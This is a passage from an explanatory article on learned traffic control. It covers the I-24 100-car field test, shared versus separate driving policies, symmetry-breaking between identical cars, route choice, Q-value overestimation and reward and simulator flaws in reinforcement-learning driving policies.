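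Even when all cars share a reward, every copy of the policy could learn to wait at the bottleneck. A car stops collecting rewards once it drives through and leaves the simulation, but if it stays behind, it keeps collecting them as others leave. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this problem by sending departing cars back to the start of the road during training.

### A hundred cars on a real highway

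The largest road test of learned traffic control took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and carmakers, sent 100 cars into the morning rush hour to reduce stop-and-go waves. These waves form when one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and drivers farther back have to stop for no visible reason. The repeated braking and accelerating wastes fuel. A car that keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave before it reaches the drivers behind.

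Experiments on a closed ring road had already shown that partly automated cars could reduce such waves. At the time of the highway test, Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* reported that the organizers expected a single equipped car to influence up to 20 surrounding cars. They had not yet analysed the data.

#### How the cars worked

People steered the 100 test cars, so they were not self-driving. In 97 of them, the software changed only the settings of the adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a chosen gap to the car in front. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers.

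The upper layer was a central program called the Speed Planner. It combined commercial traffic data, which were about three minutes old, with reports that the test cars sent every second. It then calculated target speeds for each part of the highway and sent them to the cars over the mobile network.

The lower layer was a controller in each car. In those 97 cars it was a neural network trained with PPO. Its inputs were the car's speed, the target speed, the current cruise-control settings and whether a vehicle was within about 80 metres ahead. Its outputs were a new speed setting and one of three following gaps, from about 1.2 to 2 seconds. A small computer then entered these settings by imitating presses of the cruise-control buttons on the steering wheel.

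The reward at each moment of training was

$$r = 1 - c_1 a^2 - c_2 (v - v_{\text{target}})^2 - c_3 \bar{E} - c_4 P.$$

Here $a$ is the car's acceleration, $v$ its speed and $\bar{E}$ the average fuel use of the simulated vehicles. $P$ is 1 if the gap to the car in front is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The constants $c_1$ to $c_4$ weight each term. The network thus learned to drive smoothly, stay near the target speed and save fuel, including fuel used by the cars behind.

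Other software limited the speed settings the network could choose. A new setting could be at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always had to be between 20 and 73 mph. A car travelling at a steady 40 mph could get a setting between 25 and 45 mph. The manufacturer's cruise control still did the braking.

#### Trained alone, then copied

This network, like the copied version in DeepTraffic, learned by controlling a single automated car. In the training simulator, that car followed a recorded human driver, with a line of simulated human drivers behind it. The recordings came from 60 drives on the same highway, almost nine hours in all. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents the test as scaling up single-agent methods to 100 cars.

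The 97 cars probably ran identical weights on any given day, but Lee and colleagues don't say so outright. They designed the system so they could swap controllers overnight, and *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* mentions "various control algorithms".

The cars reported to a central computer and took target speeds from it, so the test also isn't an example of coordination without messages. The cars shared a plan for how fast to drive as well as a network, and the network's inputs didn't show whether the car ahead was running the same network.

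#### What the test found

The highway was well suited to measuring the effect because 276 cameras on tall poles tracked every vehicle over about four miles. The cameras record more than 150,000 vehicles a day, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). Even so, Lee and colleagues report no overall figure for the fuel saved. The waves did not disappear, and the researchers hadn't expected them to with so few equipped cars.

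Lee and colleagues describe some suggestive episodes. On November 16, two cars with active controllers met a wave and weakened it. The wave grew again as it passed four test cars whose controllers were off, and then several active cars weakened it once more. Later that morning, traffic used an unusual amount of fuel on a stretch where all the test cars' controllers were off.

The controllers were on for 38% of the time that day and 78% the next day, when drivers had become more comfortable with them and the data connection was more reliable. No similarly large areas of high fuel use appeared on the second day. This is consistent with the controllers helping, but traffic varies from day to day, and two days are too few to rule out other causes.

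Simulations gave clearer results. *Cooperative Driving for Speed Harmonization in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (2023) tested a strategy that became part of the Speed Planner and found average energy savings of over 15% in simulated I-24 congestion, with only 4% of cars automated. That figure is a prediction for the highway, not a result of the road test.

A hand-designed controller may be enough to smooth traffic, without a learned policy. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) presents experimental evidence that a single automated car with such a controller can dissipate stop-and-go waves in dense traffic. If one car can do this, a fleet's benefit may come mostly from having many cars that smooth traffic, whether or not they run the same software.

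### Sharing a speed instead of a policy

To find out whether sameness itself helps, researchers have to vary how similar the cars are. Le Maitre and Prorok (2020), in *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic*, did this with rule-based cars on a simulated highway interchange. All the cars used the same formulas, but the numbers in the formulas could differ from car to car. The acceleration of each car follows a rule of roughly this form:

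$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

A car on an empty road accelerates until its speed $v$ reaches its target speed $v_0$. It brakes when the gap $s$ to the car in front becomes too small relative to the safe gap $s^*$. The constant $a$ sets how strongly it accelerates, and $\delta$ sets how its acceleration fades near the target speed. A second formula determines when a car changes lanes, and includes a number for the weight given to others' convenience.

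As Le Maitre and Prorok increased the differences between cars step by step, the road's capacity fell by more than 10% in every case and by more than 15% in many. Cars also changed lanes more often, and accelerated and braked harder.

Nearly all of the loss came from differences in target speed, so this result is a weaker argument for identical cars than it first appears. The researchers used Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in a result comes from each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Target speed had an index of about 0.95 for each of the three traffic measures. The index for every other input was indistinguishable from zero.

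They then gave all the cars the same target speed and let everything else vary. The remaining differences, including those in politeness, braking and vehicle length, no longer had a measurable effect.

On a highway, a car with a target speed of 80 mph catches up with one with a target speed of 60 and has to brake or change lanes. The lane change can make a third car brake. If all the cars have the same target speed, few catch up with one another, so how each would overtake matters less.

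Competing companies could therefore get most of the benefit by agreeing on target speeds and keeping the rest of their software secret, as Le Maitre and Prorok point out. A fleet with one shared policy gets a common speed automatically, but a fleet with three different policies could also adopt one, without necessarily having the same flaws in every car.

I'd be cautious about how far this result reaches, though.

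The simulation fixed the desired time gap between cars at 2 seconds, so it can't show whether differences in following distance matter. They might, because shorter gaps let a lane carry much more traffic. Ignoring car length, a lane with a car every 2 seconds carries 1,800 cars an hour, and one with a car every 1.2 seconds carries 3,000. The cars on I-24 could use either gap.

The simulated cars also all followed the same basic formulas. Two learned policies could differ in ways that adjusting these formulas couldn't reproduce. For example, one might never let another car merge, while the other stops for every car on the ramp. Le Maitre and Prorok think their formulas can imitate most controllers to some extent, but they didn't test this on learned policies.

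The I-24 test does show that a common speed plan is practical for different kinds of cars. The Nissans, Toyotas and Cadillacs in its fleet could all use target speeds from the same planner, although the Toyotas needed a different kind of controller because the software commanded their acceleration directly. The speed can also come from the roadside. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a learned system that sets variable speed limits on the same interstate, which also apply to human drivers.

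A common speed helps less where cars' paths cross. At the simulated intersection, the four DQN copies all earned the reward for driving at 7 to 9 metres per second, but crashed in most episodes. They lacked a way to decide which car goes first. Cars with different networks could in principle decide this by all obeying the yield sign.

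## When identical cars get in each other's way

Copies of a deterministic policy, such as a trained DQN, take the same action whenever they observe the same thing. This is harmless when every car should do the same thing, such as brake for a tree that has fallen across both lanes, but harmful when one car has to go first while the other waits, as at the simulated intersection.

### Two cars and one gap

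Suppose parked trucks leave a single lane free on a narrow street, and two cars from the same fleet arrive at opposite ends at the same moment. Each observes a free lane with another car at the far end. The pair gets one score, which depends on what both cars do:

| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | −10 | 1 |
| Car A yields | 1 | 0 |

A shared deterministic policy can never score 1, because both cars take the same action and get either 0 or −10. If they both yield, the scene stays the same, so they yield again at the next step and could wait forever. (Robotaxis have blocked one another in San Francisco, though not necessarily for this reason.)

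A shared policy that chooses at random does slightly better. If each car goes with probability $p$, independently of the other, the expected score is

$$2p(1-p) - 10p^2 = 2p - 12p^2.$$

The expected score is highest at $p = 1/12$, where it is also 1/12. Both cars then wait 84% of the time, one gets through 15% of the time, and they crash 0.7% of the time. With separate policies they could score 1 every time, because one car could always go and the other always yield.

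If the cars can try again after both have yielded, the chance that the standoff ends in a crash is $p/(2-p)$, or about 4% for $p = 1/12$. With $p = 1/100$ it falls to 0.5%, but the cars then need about 50 tries on average. Real cars should crash less often, because each can detect the other starting to move and brake in time.

A DQN can't learn to go one time in twelve, because it always takes the action with the higher value. During training it may switch back and forth between going and yielding. Suppose the copies yield but act at random 10% of the time, so that each goes in 5% of cases. Going is then worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 and yielding only 0.05, so the network learns to go. Once both copies go, going is worth about −9.5, and the network learns to yield again. The replay buffer slows this switching by mixing old records with new ones. When training stops, every copy takes whichever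 action has the higher value at that point.

No two camera images are exactly alike, but slightly different images usually lead to the same action unless the network has learned to use the difference. Training can teach the network that a car clearly nearer to the gap goes first. When the distances are almost equal, small sensor errors could make each car measure itself as the nearer one, and both would go.

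### How much sharing can cost

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave an example in which the loss from sharing a policy grows exponentially with the number of agents. An even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1, and all observe the same thing. They score 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

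Agents with separate policies can score 1 every time. If they share a policy that chooses 0 with probability $p$, the expected score is $2p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}$. This is highest at $p = 1/2$, so the best shared policy reaches only this fraction of the best possible score:

$$\frac{J_{\text{shared}}}{J_{\text{best}}} = \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

The best score with a shared policy is 1/2 for two agents, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten. The narrow street is the two-agent case with a heavy penalty if both cars go, which lowers the best score from 1/2 to 1/12.

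The formula applies to this game and is not a general limit on shared policies. When the same action is right for every agent, sharing a policy does not hurt performance. The game is also unusually strict because it assigns each agent to a particular half. If any even split counted, ten agents choosing at random would succeed about 25% of the time. The agents also observe nothing that could tell them apart, whereas cars usually do.

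Separate policies don't guarantee coordination either. In another example from Kuba and colleagues, two agents each choose a number, and their score is the product of the two. At first, one agent's choices average −0.25 and the other's average 0.25. If either agent alone shifts its average by 1 in the direction that looks better, the expected score rises from −0.06 to 0.19. If both shift at once, the expected score falls to −0.56. Kuba and colleagues therefore update the agents one after another, so that each update accounts for the ones before it.

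### Giving each car a number

One way to tell copies apart is to add an index to each car's input. *Mode 0* (Jiang and Gu, 2026) shows how the same weights can then produce two different choices. For example, if the index $z$ is 0 for one car and 1 for the other, the network can score its two options as $1-2z$ and $2z-1$. Each car picks the option with the higher score, so car 0, with scores of 1 and −1, picks the first, and car 1, with scores of −1 and 1, picks the second.

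This is harder in a large fleet, where a car's own number isn't enough. Car 17 may have to go first when it meets car 905 but yield when it meets car 3, so it also needs the other car's number. That could come from a radio message or a visible marking. A network with one input for every car in the fleet would need thousands of inputs, and most pairs of cars would never meet in training.

In Shen and Borrelli's parking lot, colour does this job without numbers, because each car appears in orange in its own picture. Every picture shows the lot from the same viewpoint, so even in a perfectly symmetrical standoff the orange car is at one end in one picture and at the opposite end in the other, a difference the network can learn to use.

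In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) gave an index to each of nine simulated cars at a highway merge. One car joined from a ramp, and the other eight were already in the lane. All nine ran the same network, which received every car's position, speed and lane, plus the index of the car it was driving, and output that car's acceleration.

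Yan and colleagues acknowledge that sharing a policy can rule out the best solution, but they observed no such loss. They could have missed one, since they report no comparison with nine separate networks. The index may also have added little, because the cars could already be told apart by their positions.

#### Five vehicles that ignored their index

Jiang and Gu had less success with an index when they simulated radio communication between cars. Cars can broadcast their position and speed to warn others nearby, but two cars that transmit on the same channel at once interfere with each other. In the simulation, ten vehicles on a highway each chose one of five channels every 0.1 seconds. Five of the vehicles sent safety messages, so no two of these needed to share a channel.

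The researchers compared fleets in which all five safety vehicles shared a network, each had its own, or two shared one and the other three each had their own. In their design, a shared network would run in a roadside computer that sends each vehicle its channel assignment. It would choose each channel using only that vehicle's observations, so its choices would match those of a copy inside the vehicle. The researchers trained the networks with a multi-agent form of PPO, not as DQNs.

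| Safety vehicles' method | Safety messages delivered | How often a safety vehicle shared a channel with another |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all five | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Two sharing a network, three separate | 94.9% | 0.1% |
| Five separate networks | 94.0% | 0% |
| Standard method, avoiding channels that sound busy | 89.7% | 12.6% |

If five vehicles each picked one of five channels at random, any given vehicle would share its channel $1 - (4/5)^4$, or 59%, of the time. After 5,000 training episodes, the network that served all five was still no better than chance, even though its inputs included an index. Two vehicles with a shared network learned to use different channels in all 12 training runs. Three vehicles did so in five of six runs, but much more slowly.

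Jiang and Gu attribute the failure to training rather than to a limit of shared policies. A suitable set of weights exists, and longer training or another method might produce it. But weights that training can't produce are of little use to a developer. The results for small groups are more encouraging for driving, because even in a large fleet, only the few cars that meet at a gap have to act differently from one another.

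In traffic they hadn't trained on, the separate networks delivered only about 89% of safety messages, no better than the standard method.

### Random choices, rules and messages

Random choice needs no index and no radio link, but as the narrow street shows, it can help very little when a clash has serious consequences. The copies must also draw different random numbers. Computers usually generate these from a starting value called a seed, and two cars that start from the same seed draw the same sequence. Random choice also makes testing harder, because a car that behaves well in a situation once may not do so the next time.

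A right-of-way rule uses a difference that both cars can observe to determine which goes first. The developer could enforce the rule in the software or penalize violations during training. But the rule only works where that difference exists. If cars must give way to the right and four reach a crossroads together, each has another car on its right, so all four wait. On the narrow street, neither car is on the other's right, so the fleet would need another rule, such as letting the northbound car go first.

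Cars can break even a perfect tie by exchanging messages. Suppose each car picks a random number, sends it to the other, and goes only if it has received the other's number and its own is higher. At most one car can then go, so a lost message causes a delay but doesn't send both cars into the gap. The method depends on truthful messages, and it works between two companies' cars only if both companies use it.

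Jiang and Gu tested whether a central computer could coordinate vehicles' use of radio channels by sending them messages. A roadside computer assigned each vehicle a channel based on the vehicles' positions, without any learning, and 99.3% of safety messages got through. But the delivery rate for the other five vehicles was 66%, compared with 96% under separate networks. When vehicles arrived at random and 30% of the computer's instructions went missing, safety delivery fell only from 98.6% to 97.7%. If the computer failed completely, the vehicles went back to the standard method, which delivered roughly 89%. Jiang and Gu note that, on balance, the simplifications in their simulation favour their own proposal.

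### When every car takes the same route

Identical choices can also crowd a road. Suppose 100 cars can use either of two routes, each of which takes 10 minutes plus 0.1 minutes for every car on it. An even split gives everyone a 15-minute trip. If all 100 cars apply the same deterministic policy to the same traffic report, they all take the same route and the trip takes 20 minutes. If each car picks a route at random, the average trip takes about 15.05 minutes. Random choice works far better here than on the narrow street because a roughly even split is good enough.

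Cars that leave later can also take account of earlier cars' choices. Simulations of cars that learn have found smaller and more mixed effects than this example suggests.

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Each driver had a fixed trip and three possible routes. After 1,000 simulated days, 377 of the drivers became automated cars. Each car chose its route with its own deep Q-network (DQN), which took in the recent route choices of other vehicles on the same trip. The human drivers kept their habits for the next 3,000 days while the cars trained, then both adapted for another 2,000. The table shows how average travel times changed under three of the goals the researchers gave the cars.

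| Goal of the automated cars | Automated cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten their own trips | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten everyone's trips | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Delay human drivers | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The selfish cars gained partly by filling the best routes, which led some human drivers to move to worse ones, but traffic as a whole became slightly faster. Cars with the goal of helping everyone made traffic slower, perhaps because each car could learn little from a reward that depended on so many others. Each car had its own network, so these figures show the effect of sharing a goal, not of sharing weights.

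Learning cars did more harm in a much simpler simulation. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) gave 22 drivers a choice between a short route and a longer one that had priority. Trips were quickest, at an average of 53.1 seconds, when everyone took the short route. A single learning car soon learned to take that route, whether it used a DQN or another method.

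The researchers then let ten cars learn at once by independent Q-learning, in which each car treats the others as part of its surroundings. The average trip rose to 68.3 seconds, 29% longer than before, and human drivers were delayed almost as much as the automated cars. After about 8,000 simulated days, the cars were still choosing between the routes almost at random. The best method, a multi-agent PPO, cut the average to 54.0 seconds but needed more than 6,000 days, or over 16 years of commuting. When human drivers could also change their routes in response, the average trip ended at 72.3 seconds even with this method.

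The harm here came from many cars learning at the same time, and it didn't require identical weights. A company could avoid it by finishing training in simulation and then installing a fixed policy. That would need a simulator with realistic human drivers, which Psarou and colleagues argue does not yet exist.

#### Charging cars for the delay they cause

A developer can also change what the cars try to achieve. Psarou and Gaweł (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, added to each car's reward the delay it causes to others. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tested this idea on the road networks of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. The reward for car $i$ is

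$$r_i = -e_i - \beta m_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the car's own travel time and $\beta$ sets how much the delay to others counts. The marginal cost $m_i$ is the total travel time of all other vehicles, minus what that total would be if car $i$ stayed off the road.

For example, suppose one route takes a car 10 minutes but delays 60 other cars by 2 seconds each, or 2 minutes in total. Another route takes it 11 minutes and delays no other cars. With $\beta = 0$ the car takes the faster route. With $\beta = 1$ the faster route scores −12 and the slower one −11, so the car takes the slower one.

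In Ingolstadt, when 40% of vehicles were automated and selfish, other vehicles' travel times rose by 1.7%. Adding the marginal cost reduced the increase to 1.1% and also shortened the automated cars' trips. Giving too much weight to others' delays slowed traffic as a whole.

Calculating the marginal cost takes many extra simulations, because each simulated day must be rerun once for every automated car, with that car removed. For 400 cars and 10,000 days, that means four million extra runs. Limiting the calculation to the cars that affect traffic most gave similar results with much less computation.

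### Meeting cars with other habits

Conventions that copies learn among themselves can fail with another company's cars as well as with people. On the narrow street, company A's cars might learn that the northbound car goes first, and company B's cars that the southbound car does. Every encounter within either fleet would then score 1.

But when a northbound A car meets a southbound B car, both go and score −10. With the directions swapped, both yield and score 0. If the two cases are equally common, mixed encounters average −5, far worse than two cars choosing at random. Tests within either fleet would not reveal this problem.

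People are harder to predict than either fleet, since some push ahead, some wait and some wave the other driver through. A network trained only with copies of itself has no records of these reactions, so its Q-values for encounters with people come from situations that only look similar.

There is some evidence that a policy can do worse when its partners change. The intersection DQN did worse once copies of itself replaced the rule-based cars it had trained among. In Jiang and Gu's radio experiment, safety delivery fell from 99.3% to 96.9% when a fifth of the vehicles ignored the roadside computer and used the standard method, and to 94.2% when half of them did. These are mixtures of different methods, though, not of two separately trained driving policies.

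Yan and colleagues tested their merging cars with different driving styles. They varied how much priority each of the eight cars in the lane gave to keeping its speed, which made some more aggressive. They trained one network on many combinations of styles so that it could adapt quickly to a new one, and another on a single combination. Both networks then adapted to 50 new combinations, with 100 starting positions for each.

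The network with varied training had no collisions in 5,000 runs, and the other had six. If the two were equally safe, all six collisions would come from the same network about 3% of the time, or more often if several came from the same combination. This is modest evidence that varied training helps. It doesn't show how a finished policy would perform among unfamiliar cars, because all nine cars shared the network and so adapted together.

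A more direct test would put two companies' finished policies on the same simulated street, in every combination of positions, and compare their scores with what each policy scores when it drives only among copies of itself. The companies wouldn't have to reveal their weights, since the simulator needs only the actions each network chooses. Narrow streets and parking lots would be good places to start, because traffic law often leaves drivers there to work out who goes first.

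## Where flaws in a learned driving policy come from

Clashes between copies need at least two cars, but a policy can also have flaws that would cause a crash even if only one car ran it. These flaws arise in training, where chance plays a large part, for example in which records the program draws from the replay buffer. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and the developer copies them, errors included, into every car.

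### Overestimated actions

A DQN's training target includes the value of the best next action. The true values are unknown, so the program uses the highest of the network's estimates, which is likely to be too high.

Suppose five actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The highest estimate is −1 only if all five are too low, which happens in one case out of $2^5 = 32$. In the other 31 cases it is +1, so on average it is

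$$\frac{31}{32}\times 1 + \frac{1}{32}\times(-1) = \frac{30}{32} \approx 0.94.$$

Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is almost a point too high. With a discount factor of 0.9, this makes the target for the previous action 0.84 too high, and further updates spread the error to earlier situations.

This happens whatever the source of the errors, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). Suppose $m$ actions all have the true value $V$, and the estimates average out to $V$ but have a mean squared error of $C$. Then

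$$\max_a Q(s,a) \ge V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

With five actions and a mean squared error of 1, the highest estimate is at least 0.5 too high.

Overestimation does no harm if it raises all values equally, because the best action still has the highest value. Uneven overestimation can make the network choose a worse action. Suppose pulling out in front of a truck is really worth −0.5 and waiting is worth 0. If training leaves the first estimate 1 point too high and the second correct, the network values pulling out at 0.5, so the car pulls out. A thousand copies of this network would all pull out, because they share the same error in their weights rather than making independent errors that might cancel out.

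In two Atari games where overestimation was extreme, van Hasselt and colleagues found that the DQN's scores fell when it set in. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the next action and the older target network to value it:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(o', \arg\max_{a'} Q(o',a';\theta);\, \theta_-\big).$$

If the two networks' errors were independent, the chosen action in the five-action example would on average get its correct value of 0. But the target network is an earlier copy of the current one, so it tends to have the same errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, therefore trained two sets of Q-values on different batches of records, using each to value the actions chosen by the other. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games.

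Some evidence from driving also suggests that errors in the target matter. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, Xie and Liu (2026) tested a DQN and three other methods at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. Each method controlled one car, using nine levels of braking and acceleration, while four other cars drove straight through at constant speed. The DQN's car collided in 79 of 20,000 test runs (0.4%), the worst result of the four methods. The rate was 1.06% when all four other cars crossed its path.

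The best method, which collided once, valued each action by simulating the rest of the drive, so its targets contained no estimates from a network. Xie and Liu attribute the DQN's poorer result to estimation errors that enter the target and accumulate, though the experiment doesn't separate overestimation from other errors. All 79 collisions were avoidable, since a numerical search found a safe way across from every starting position, but the search took about six minutes per decision, too slow for use in a car. The simulated cars were points that collided only when they came within half a metre of each other, so the percentages shouldn't be read as crash rates for real cars.

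A policy trained with Double DQN also needs a separate safety check. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) used Double DQN for a group of simulated cars but still blocked high-risk actions, because a network that only approximates the true value of each action may choose a dangerous one.

### Situations missing from training

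A DQN gives every action a value in every situation, including situations unlike any in its training, and it has no output to flag a situation as unfamiliar. If the cars share a replay buffer, none of them trains on an event that is missing from the buffer.

In *Analyzing Knowledge Transfer in Deep Q-Networks for Autonomously Handling Multiple Intersections*, Isele, Cosgun and Fujimura (2017) studied deep Q-networks that decided when a stopped car should enter an intersection. They trained one network for each of five manoeuvres, then tested each network, unchanged, on the other four. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a collision.

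| Manoeuvre | Network trained on right turns | Network trained on this manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| Left turn | 12.3% | 3.65% |
| Straight across | 12.7% | 2.34% |
| Left turn across two lanes | 29.8% | 8.15% |
| Straight across six lanes | 41.2% | 21.4% |

The six-lane crossing was hard for all of the networks, so only about half of the 41.2% comes from using the wrong network. Isele and colleagues point out that a car turning right can ignore traffic that matters in the other manoeuvres. Training a network only on right turns therefore does not teach it about that traffic.

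Training a policy on the missing situations later can create new flaws. When the researchers trained a single network on all five manoeuvres in sequence, it got worse at some of the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

These networks were small and the study is old, but newer and much larger driving models also have trouble with unfamiliar situations. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned models in the CARLA simulator on pairs of routes that differed in one respect, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. The models' success rates were 22.8% lower on average on the unfamiliar route. When the researchers blocked the road with a wall, usually one printed with a picture of a road, the four strongest models fell from nearly perfect scores to zero.

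A policy can also fail when it has accurate information about its surroundings. One of those four, PlanT 2.0, gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator, but its score on completely blocked roads still fell by 69.5%. Gerstenecker and colleagues think it was fitted too closely to the sizes and locations of the obstacles in its training data. A rule-based planner lost only 1.8% of its success rate across the benchmark, but it had an advantage because the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new situations.

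Which situations are missing from training data depends partly on the data's source. People rarely drive along the very edge of the road, so recordings of human driving contain few examples of how to get back from there. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, a policy trained to imitate people drifted off the road from such a position. The same kind of network trained by self-play slowed down and returned to its lane, since it had often been near the edge during training.

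Self-play can also leave flaws in a policy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with PPO among copies of themselves. A policy caused almost no collisions in traffic made up of copies, but about ten times as many among cars following a standard rule-based model. Training for up to 100 billion steps didn't eliminate the difference. *CounterPlay* (2026) found that failures to yield and to finish in time also persisted after that much self-play. Its method returns to a moment before a failure and has the policy learn from a different driving style. On difficult scenes, this raised scores by 7.9 points more than continued ordinary training did.

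### Missing information

Sometimes the correct action depends on something that isn't in the observation. Two drivers may approach an intersection at the same speed and distance, one intending to yield and the other not. If the network receives only their current positions and movements, the two inputs are identical, so it computes the same Q-values for both.

Tram, Jansson and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning*, studied this case. Their reward was up to 1 for crossing, depending on how quickly the car did it, and −2 for a collision. Suppose that 95% of drivers who approach in a certain way yield. Going at once is then worth about

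$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 2 = 0.85.$$

If waiting is worth 0.7, the car goes, and in this simplified case it hits one driver in twenty. The network's values are correct averages, so more training on the same observations wouldn't help. A second copy of the network wouldn't help either, because it receives the same kind of input.

In the experiment, a car met up to four other cars at one or two intersections. Some of the other drivers never yielded, some always did, and some only slowed down. The car could keep its speed, stop before the intersection or keep its distance from a chosen vehicle. Tram and colleagues compared a plain DQN with a version that had a memory layer, which carries information over from earlier observations.

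| Network | Crossed successfully | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 87.5% | 1.75% | about 10.8% |
| DQN with memory | 98% | 0.85% | about 1.2% |

A car that has already begun to slow down is more likely to yield, and the network with memory could use such clues. The collision rates are rough because each evaluation had only 300 runs, so a rate of 1.75% means about five collisions. Tram and colleagues also counted a collision when the safety areas around two cars overlapped, and they expected a separate safety system to intervene at that point in a real car.

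Even a policy with memory can't detect a cyclist who has been behind a wall the whole time. Isele and colleagues assumed every car was always visible. Sisask and colleagues trained their policies for Tartu with perfect detection of everything nearby. They say training will have to include hidden objects and detection errors before the policies can work on real streets.

### What the reward leaves out

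The Tartu policies also show how a network can earn a high reward by driving badly. They learned with PPO, but a DQN trained on the same reward could also learn to do this.

In training, a car lost points if it crossed the stop line at a red light. The line spanned only the lane entering the intersection, so the policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the line. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations in the CARLA simulator and attributed about 16% of them to this maneuver. They suggest an extra penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

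The reward also omitted right of way. The researchers set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the side road's stop line from the network changed the outcome in only one scene. This works while both cars run the policy, but a human driver on the main road wouldn't expect to have to yield.

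The policy also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. In 15% of scenes where a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove across in front of them.

All copies inherit such behaviour because it scores well under the reward that produced their weights. Further training with the same reward would tend to preserve it.

### A simulator unlike the road

Most of the other red-light violations happened because the policy had learned the training simulator's red-light rule, which differs from CARLA's. The training simulator penalized a car for touching a red stop line, while CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the intersection when the light changes.

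Cars also respond differently in different simulators. Sisask and colleagues varied the strength of each training car's steering and acceleration by up to 10% up or down, without giving the network these values. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no real progress. If a simulator models a car's steering incorrectly, every copy of the policy is trained on the wrong steering response.

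A simulator-based test can also miss a weakness. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined six leading models that turn camera images into driving plans. On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores short plans starting from recorded drives, the four models with NAVSIM scores planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When all six models had to drive the turns in photorealistic simulators, their average success rate was 36%, and the best result was 68%. In most failed turns, the car left the road, hit an object beside it or did not make the turn. Few failures involved another vehicle.

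Models did better on simulators that their developers had used. Five models, including one built by Gao and colleagues, had such a simulator. They passed 64% of turns on it and 36% on the other two. All of these comparisons are between simulators, so they don't measure how much worse models do on a real road than in a simulator.

### How much a rare policy failure matters

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, calculated how policy failures compare with failures of perception, the software that detects what is around the car. In their model, a car moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, fast or slow, and braking for a hazard or not. The rates at which it changes state come from recordings of human driving at up to 80 km/h. The car can crash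 only while there is a hazard, either because perception misses it or because the policy responds badly after perception has detected it.

The table shows the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving, when only one part can fail.

| Part that can fail | Assumed failure figure | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
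| Policy | 1 in 100,000 | 1.2% | just over 2% |

With a policy failure figure of 1 in a million, the chance of any accident stayed well below 1%. The policy in the table thus caused 12 to 17 times as many accidents as perception did, with a failure figure a hundred times smaller. (Popov and colleagues write of two orders of magnitude, which is more than these numbers support.)

The comparison is less striking than it looks, because the perception figure is a probability per hazard, while the policy figure is a rate over time, presumably per hour spent facing hazards, since the model's other rates are hourly. Perception failures were also fairly mild from the start because, by assumption, the car in the perception runs always noticed an overlooked hazard after a short delay and couldn't crash before then.

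The policy rates are also assumptions, and they cover the policy together with any safety monitor. Research networks without a monitor perform far worse than these rates assume. At ten crossings an hour, Xie and Liu's DQN would collide about once every 25 hours. Gao and colleagues cite a test on 28 kinds of dangerous events in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner.

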